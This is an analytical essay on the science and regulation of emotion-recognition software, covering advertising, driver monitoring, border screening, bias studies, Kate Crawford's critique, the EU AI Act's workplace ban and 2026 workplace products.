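On a neuromarketing podcast hosted by Dooley, Barrett questioned the use of "facial coding" to gauge true emotion in advertising research. But she accepts that software will be more accurate when it pools many people's reactions than when it judges individuals. She told Scientific American that a result only slightly better than random becomes statistically meaningful in a large group.

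Suppose, for example, that 35% of amused viewers smile at an advert, as do 10% of those who are not amused. If the first advert amuses 600 of 1,000 viewers, it gets 250 smiles. If the second amuses 400 of another 1,000, it gets 200. Two equally funny adverts would rarely differ this much by chance, so the advertiser has learned something useful. But 390 of the 750 people who did not smile at the first advert were amused, so the lack of a smile is poor evidence that a particular viewer was not amused.

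Averaging removes only errors that cancel out. If an advert makes people smile from embarrassment, a bigger audience produces more embarrassed smiles. Affectiva tries to account for differences between countries by comparing results with norms from more than 90 markets, and says its measurements are related to sales and to how widely people share an advert. Those are the right outcomes to check, because an advertiser who can predict sales from smiles doesn't need to know what the smiles mean. Mistakes also do less harm here than in hiring, since the usual result is a slightly worse advert.

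Companies can also use the same methods on people who have not agreed to take part in a test. At a conference in Liverpool in February 2020, the Texas company Zenus used 24 discreetly placed cameras to score visitors for "happiness" and "engagement". After another event, it told Hilton that puppies and ice cream had engaged guests more than the open bar. Pooling people's scores may make such a comparison more accurate, but it does not mean that they have consented. Affectiva says it obtains consent for every face video.

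### Drowsy drivers and angry drivers

Affectiva also sold its technology to the car industry. Gabi Zijderveld, its chief marketing officer, told MIT Technology Review that such software could protect drivers. She wanted industry-wide standards that would make emotion tracking opt-in. Driver monitoring covers several tasks, and Barrett's critique applies more to some than to others.

A camera can detect distraction by measuring how long the driver's eyes are off the road. Looking away is dangerous whatever the driver feels, so the system doesn't need to infer an emotion. Detecting drowsiness does require an inference, but long eyelid closures are part of falling asleep, and engineers can check the software against reaction times or brain recordings. The measurement can still fail, for example if the software classifies hooded eyes as closed, but engineers can find and correct that fault without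 a theory of emotion.

A system that reports a driver's anger has all the problems of the interview software. A driver may scowl at low sun or a confusing junction, and no independent measure can confirm that he was angry. If the aim is to prevent aggressive driving, hard braking and tailgating are more direct evidence. El Kaliouby has herself stressed the need for context in cars. *Empathic AI Making Headway; Skeptics Abound*, published by AI in Business, includes in that context how much time is passing and what the driver's hands are doing.

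El Kaliouby also explained there why Affectiva and Smart Eye, a Swedish eye-tracking company that supplied carmakers, decided to "join forces" instead of competing. Smart Eye bought Affectiva in 2021. Affectiva's advertising business continued after the purchase. Smart Eye's *The Validity of Facial Emotion Recognition Technologies* (2023) features the head of Affectiva's media analytics unit answering critics, and links to the Barrett interview. Affectiva says it does not license its technology for surveillance or security, but its statement does not mention hiring, the use Baker alleged.

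### Airport and border screening

In a 2014 New York Times op-ed, Barrett objected to the training of US airport screeners and FBI agents to spot emotions in faces. These security programmes relied on human observers. The airport programme, Screening Passengers by Observation Techniques, began in 2007 with training that Paul Ekman had designed. Officers watched passengers for dozens of signs of stress, fear or deception. According to Scientific American, scientists, members of Congress and the American Civil Liberties Union criticised it as inaccurate and racially biased.

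In November 2013 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reached a similar view of the evidence and advised limiting the programme's future funding. The Transportation Security Administration had by then spent about $900 million on it. The auditors cited reviews of more than 400 studies which found that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. They also found that officers at some airports referred passengers for extra screening far more often than officers at others, which suggests that they were not applying the signs consistently. In 2017 the auditors found no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs on the agency's revised list. That year the agency moved its specialist behaviour officers into the ordinary screening workforce.

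These findings do not directly test Barrett's claim about faces, because the signs also included other behaviour. They concern a longer chain of inference, in which an officer infers fear from a movement and then bad intent from the fear. The second inference can be wrong even when the first is right, because some people are afraid of flying.

Software trials have been based on the same reasoning. In 2019 Hungary, Latvia and Greece piloted iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded system for questioning travellers before they reached the border. It looked for deception in microexpressions, which are very brief facial movements that some psychologists believe reveal concealed emotions. The project ended that year. Ekman himself told Nature that he had written to some of the world's biggest software companies asking for evidence that their emotion-recognition products worked, and had received no reply.

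Even a good detector would also be hard to use at a border, because serious deception is presumably very rare there. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 travellers are lying about something important, and that software judges liars and honest people correctly 90% of the time, a generous assumption. It would flag 90 liars and 9,990 honest travellers. Border guards who questioned everyone flagged would interview 111 honest people for each liar, and would miss the other 10 liars.

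## How journalists, Kate Crawford and lawmakers used the argument

Headlines about the 2019 review were often stronger than its text, including one by its publisher, the Association for Psychological Science. The association titled its press release of 18 July 2019 *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns*. It gave a notice on its website a milder title, *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, and linked there to coverage by The Washington Post, Forbes, The Verge and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

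"Outdated" suggests that newer science has settled the matter, whereas Barrett and colleagues mostly complain that scientists know too little. They call it "premature" to use the technology to decide what people feel, and they ask for more research. But they also say, more harshly, that attempts to read feelings from facial movements without considering context are "at best incomplete" and at worst entirely lack validity, however sophisticated the algorithm.

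The Verge's headline that emotion recognition "can't be trusted" is fair for an employer judging one applicant. It would be too strong if applied to every use, including comparing two adverts across a large audience.

Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, went further in an article that the ACLU of Florida carried. He wrote that the five scientists had unanimously found "no scientific support" for the assumption that observers can readily infer emotion from facial movements. The word "readily" is important because the review did find some support for a link. Stanley also quoted the review's warning that its findings do not mean people move their faces at random, so a careful reader could see that it had not ruled out a link. He then argued that it "stands to reason" that the same is true of body language and gait. That may be true, but the review covered faces, and a claim about gait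 needs its own evidence.

The AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, based a policy demand on the criticism. Kate Crawford, who co-founded the institute and studies the social effects of AI, was the first-named author of its annual report, *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019). The first of the report's twelve recommendations was that regulators ban emotion recognition from "important decisions that impact people's lives and access to opportunities", such as hiring, insurance prices, pain assessments and school performance. The institute wanted companies to stop deploying it in the meantime. It cited the technology's "contested scientific foundations", a more accurate description of the evidence than "no scientific support". However, its definition of emotion recognition also included software that claims to detect personality and mental health, which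 Barrett and her co-authors had not reviewed.

### Crawford's account of why the theory spread

Barrett attributes the survival of the common view to essentialism, a habit of mind, whereas Crawford, in *The Atlas of AI* (2021), attributes it largely to money and convenience. Crawford writes that in 1965 Ekman was studying non-verbal behaviour in clinical settings and looking for funding when he met Lee Hough of the Advanced Research Projects Agency, part of the US Department of Defense. Ekman admitted that he did not know how to do cross-cultural research. Hough sat in Ekman's office for a day and wrote the proposal, and Ekman received about $1 million.

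According to Crawford, Hough was in a hurry because a senator had caught him using social science as cover for intelligence work in Chile. She adds that the information could have helped to overthrow Salvador Allende's government. That detail cannot be right as she tells it, because Allende did not become president until 1970.

The grant paid for Ekman's first studies of how people in different countries matched posed photographs to emotions. Crawford takes her main objection to the method from the historian Ruth Leys, who finds it circular. Ekman assumed that the faces in his photographs were free of cultural influence because people everywhere recognised them, and also that people recognised them because they were free of that influence. The objection applies to how Ekman interpreted his results, but it does not account for the finding that people who had seen few Western faces matched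 the photographs to emotions more often than chance would predict.

Computer scientists later found the theory convenient because it gave them a handful of categories, each with visible signs, that they could apply in any country. "The theory fit what the tools could do," Crawford writes. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion*, her adaptation of the chapter for The Atlantic, Crawford (2021) describes how training data was then built around the theory. In 1992 Ekman co-wrote a National Science Foundation report recommending a shared database of faces, and within a year the Department of Defense was funding a collection of photographs. Laboratories then assembled images of people posing joy, fear and the other emotions on request. Researchers later added spontaneous expressions but still labelled them with Ekman's coding system.

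This history helps explain why engineers could cite one side of a scientific argument as settled fact and move on to improving their accuracy scores. It doesn't show that Ekman was wrong, since the same defence agency funded much of early computer science, including work that nobody now disputes.

Crawford also traces emotion recognition back to physiognomy, the old practice of judging character from facial features. The two are similar only up to a point, because a smile does carry some information about happiness, while the shape of a skull reveals nothing about honesty. Crawford herself notes that Guillaume Duchenne, the nineteenth-century neurologist whose photographs influenced Darwin and Ekman, had replaced vague claims about character with a narrower study of expression.

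Crawford relies heavily on Barrett for the claim that the products do not work. In the book, she calls the 2019 review "definitive" and says it found no reliable evidence that anyone can accurately predict a person's emotional state from the face. This is defensible if "accurately" means accurately enough to judge an individual. In an August 2021 essay for TIME, Crawford wrote that the review had found "no reliable correlation between facial expression and genuine emotion". That is wrong, because the review reported an average correlation of .31.

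### Whether accurate software would be acceptable

A better product would solve the problem if emotion recognition is objectionable because it does not work, but would make it worse if employers and police should not be monitoring feelings at all.

Barrett's public case rests almost entirely on the first objection. A good enough vendor could answer the questions she wants buyers to ask. But her remedy, studying the same person across many situations, conflicts with the second objection because it would require far closer monitoring of staff.

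In TIME, Kate Crawford asks for scientific safeguards like those for medicines and vaccines, which suggests that a product could be sold once it had passed its trials. She goes further in *The Atlas of AI*, where she wants people to question the emotional categories and their political consequences "instead of trying to build more systems". She describes one motive behind the field as a desire to extract more information about people than they are willing to give, a problem that trials would not address.

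Crawford's example of the political danger is a conservative blog that ran videos of the US congresswoman Ilhan Omar through commercial face and speech software, including Amazon's. The blogger claimed that Omar's lie score exceeded her "truth baseline", and several outlets then called her a pathological liar. A scientific-looking score was enough to cause this, whether or not the software could detect lies.

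Dincer and Crawford (2022) raise both objections in *Comments of the Knowing Machines Research Project*, a submission to the US Federal Trade Commission, which was considering rules on commercial surveillance. They argue that vendors deceive their business customers about what the tools can do, and that the tools threaten privacy by encouraging surveillance of intimate emotions. An employer who buys a useless product is a victim under the first objection and the one doing the surveillance under the second.

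Workers seem to think that software can invade their emotional privacy even if it cannot detect emotions. The 15 US adults interviewed for *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) saw the technology as a deep violation of privacy. The researchers suggest that it may also enforce an employer's expectations about which emotions staff should display. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these views are, but it is easy to understand how the software could enforce such expectations. A call-centre agent who knows that software scores cheerfulness has a reason to sound cheerful, whether or not the score reflects her feelings.

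Ellen Cushing ended her May 2026 feature in The Atlantic on the same worry. As The Decoder summarises it, she finds a future in which the software works more troubling than today's flawed systems, because staff would have the extra job of "making the emotion robot think that I'm sufficiently cheerful". Cushing is right that accuracy could make matters worse, but not quite for this reason, which fits today's software better. A worker can satisfy a smile detector by smiling. If the software really detected feelings, a forced smile would not be enough, and she would have to be cheerful or lose the option of keeping her unhappiness to herself.

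### Bias is a separate fault

Crawford and Cushing both cite a 2018 study by Lauren Rhue, then at Wake Forest University. Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial products, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Both gave Black players more negative emotional scores than other players, according to Inavate's *NYU report calls for strict curbs on AI emotion-detection software*. Face++ rated them as more aggressive, and Microsoft's product scored them higher for contempt. Crawford adds that the difference remained after accounting for how much the players smiled.

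If two men smile equally and the software scores one of them as angrier because of his race, it is responding to something other than facial movement. The cause could be how the software measures darker faces or labels from people who see Black faces as angrier, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. The study does not measure how often the software was right, because nobody asked the players how they felt.

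A vendor could remove this bias and still have a bad product. In the earlier example of 1,000 interview answers, only 14 of the 110 scowls were angry, which left 96 false alarms. If Black and white candidates each gave 1,000 such answers, and biased software also labeled 40 more of the Black candidates' calm answers as angry, Black candidates would get 136 false alarms and white candidates would get 96. Correcting the bias would bring both groups to 96, but about seven in eight alarms would still be false.

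Crawford's argument about power would still apply if the software were equally accurate for all employees, because a company could use it only on those in the call centre.

### The European ban

The European Union came closest to writing Barrett's argument into law. Recital 44 of its AI Act, part of the preamble that explains the binding articles, expresses serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition and lists its key shortcomings as "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". Barrett and colleagues had listed the same three shortcomings in the same order and in nearly the same words.

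The recital cites no source, but an earlier draft makes it very unlikely that its resemblance to the 2019 review is a coincidence. In its negotiating position of June 2023, the European Parliament explained each of the three terms, in brackets. It explained reliability by saying that emotion categories are "neither reliably expressed through" nor clearly associated with a common set of movements. The review contains the phrase "neither reliably expressed through nor perceived from a common set of facial movements". The Parliament did not name the review either, so the evidence for borrowing is the wording, and the drafters may have found it in someone else's summary.

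Barrett and her colleagues listed shortcomings in the scientific research on faces. In the recital, lawmakers presented these shortcomings as flaws in AI systems, including systems that analyse voices or heartbeats, which the review did not cover.

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act prohibits companies from selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban also covers job applicants, but it applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as the face, voice or pulse. It therefore doesn't cover software that infers mood from typed messages.

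The Act still allows police forces, border agencies, shops and advertisers to use emotion recognition in the EU. It classes most such systems as high-risk, which makes them subject to testing and oversight requirements. A successor to the iBorderCtrl trial would not be illegal simply because it inferred emotions.

Doubts about the science cannot explain why lawmakers banned the technology at work and in education but not in policing or border control. A scowl is no better a sign of anger at a border than in an office, and a wrong inference may harm a traveller more than an employee. The medical exception is also hard to justify if the technology does not work. Recital 44 also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, which is closer to Crawford's argument than to Barrett's. But police and border guards have at least as much power over the people they question, so the exemption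 for them looks like a political compromise.

In a 2024 essay, Barrett wrongly wrote that the EU's AI Act, "passed in 2023", bars emotion recognition in policing. The Parliament's 2023 position would have banned it in policing and border control, but the deal negotiators reached that December left out both bans. The EU formally adopted the Act in 2024.

### Microsoft's withdrawal

According to the same essay, Microsoft withdrew its emotion-recognition feature "shortly after" the 2019 review, but the company announced this on 21 June 2022, almost three years later.

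Microsoft's stated reasons overlap with Barrett's. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that experts had pointed to "the lack of scientific consensus on the definition of 'emotions'", as Dincer and Crawford report. She also cited the difficulty of generalising across regions, demographic groups and uses, and heightened privacy concerns. Microsoft also worried that customers could use the feature to discriminate unfairly. It kept emotion recognition in Seeing AI, an app that describes their surroundings to people with impaired vision. Crawford was publicly criticising such products throughout this period and worked at Microsoft Research.

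In a 2021 ethics review, Google decided not to add new emotions to its image-analysis service, partly because facial cues mean different things across cultures, but it kept the existing four: joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. Amazon warned customers that its Rekognition service did not determine a person's "internal emotional state", but its website suggested that shops could use the service to track their customers' emotions over time. The warning is close to Barrett's distinction between a facial movement and a feeling, but the suggested use is inconsistent with that distinction.

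### What employers could buy in 2026

By the time of Cushing's feature, workplace products were analysing much more than faces. The insurer MetLife was monitoring the pitch and tone of its call-centre agents' voices. Burger King was piloting a headset chatbot called Patty that rated how friendly employees were to customers. The furniture maker Framery had tested office chairs with sensors for heart rate, breathing and nervousness, and a company called Imentiv was marketing emotional analysis for hiring. Aware, which plugs into the messaging service Slack, and Microsoft's Azure both offered sentiment analysis of staff messages.

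The 2019 review's evidence about faces bears directly on few of these cases. Barrett made a broader claim to The Atlantic about voices and bodies. Testing that claim on MetLife's agents would require recordings of their voices and some independent record of how they felt.

The EU ban would cover several of the same products if European employers used them. A chair that infers nervousness from a pulse would be allowed only for medical or safety reasons. The ban would apply to Patty if it inferred an emotion from an employee's voice, but not if it only checked for words such as "please". It would not cover software that reads staff messages, although an employee might find such software more intrusive than a camera.

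Employers in the United States may not have to tell staff that they are using emotion-recognition tools, according to Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade*. The size of the market is uncertain. Cushing cites an estimate that the global market will triple to $9 billion by 2030, which implies a starting size of about $3 billion. In 2021, Crawford repeated a forecast that it would reach $56 billion by 2024. The two estimates may define the market differently, but both critics and vendors have had reasons to quote large numbers.

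MorphCast, whose software Cushing had tried on herself, responded to the European ban by moving its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area. The move brought it closer to American customers, but it still could not sell the same workplace product in Italy, because the Act also applies to foreign companies that supply the EU market.
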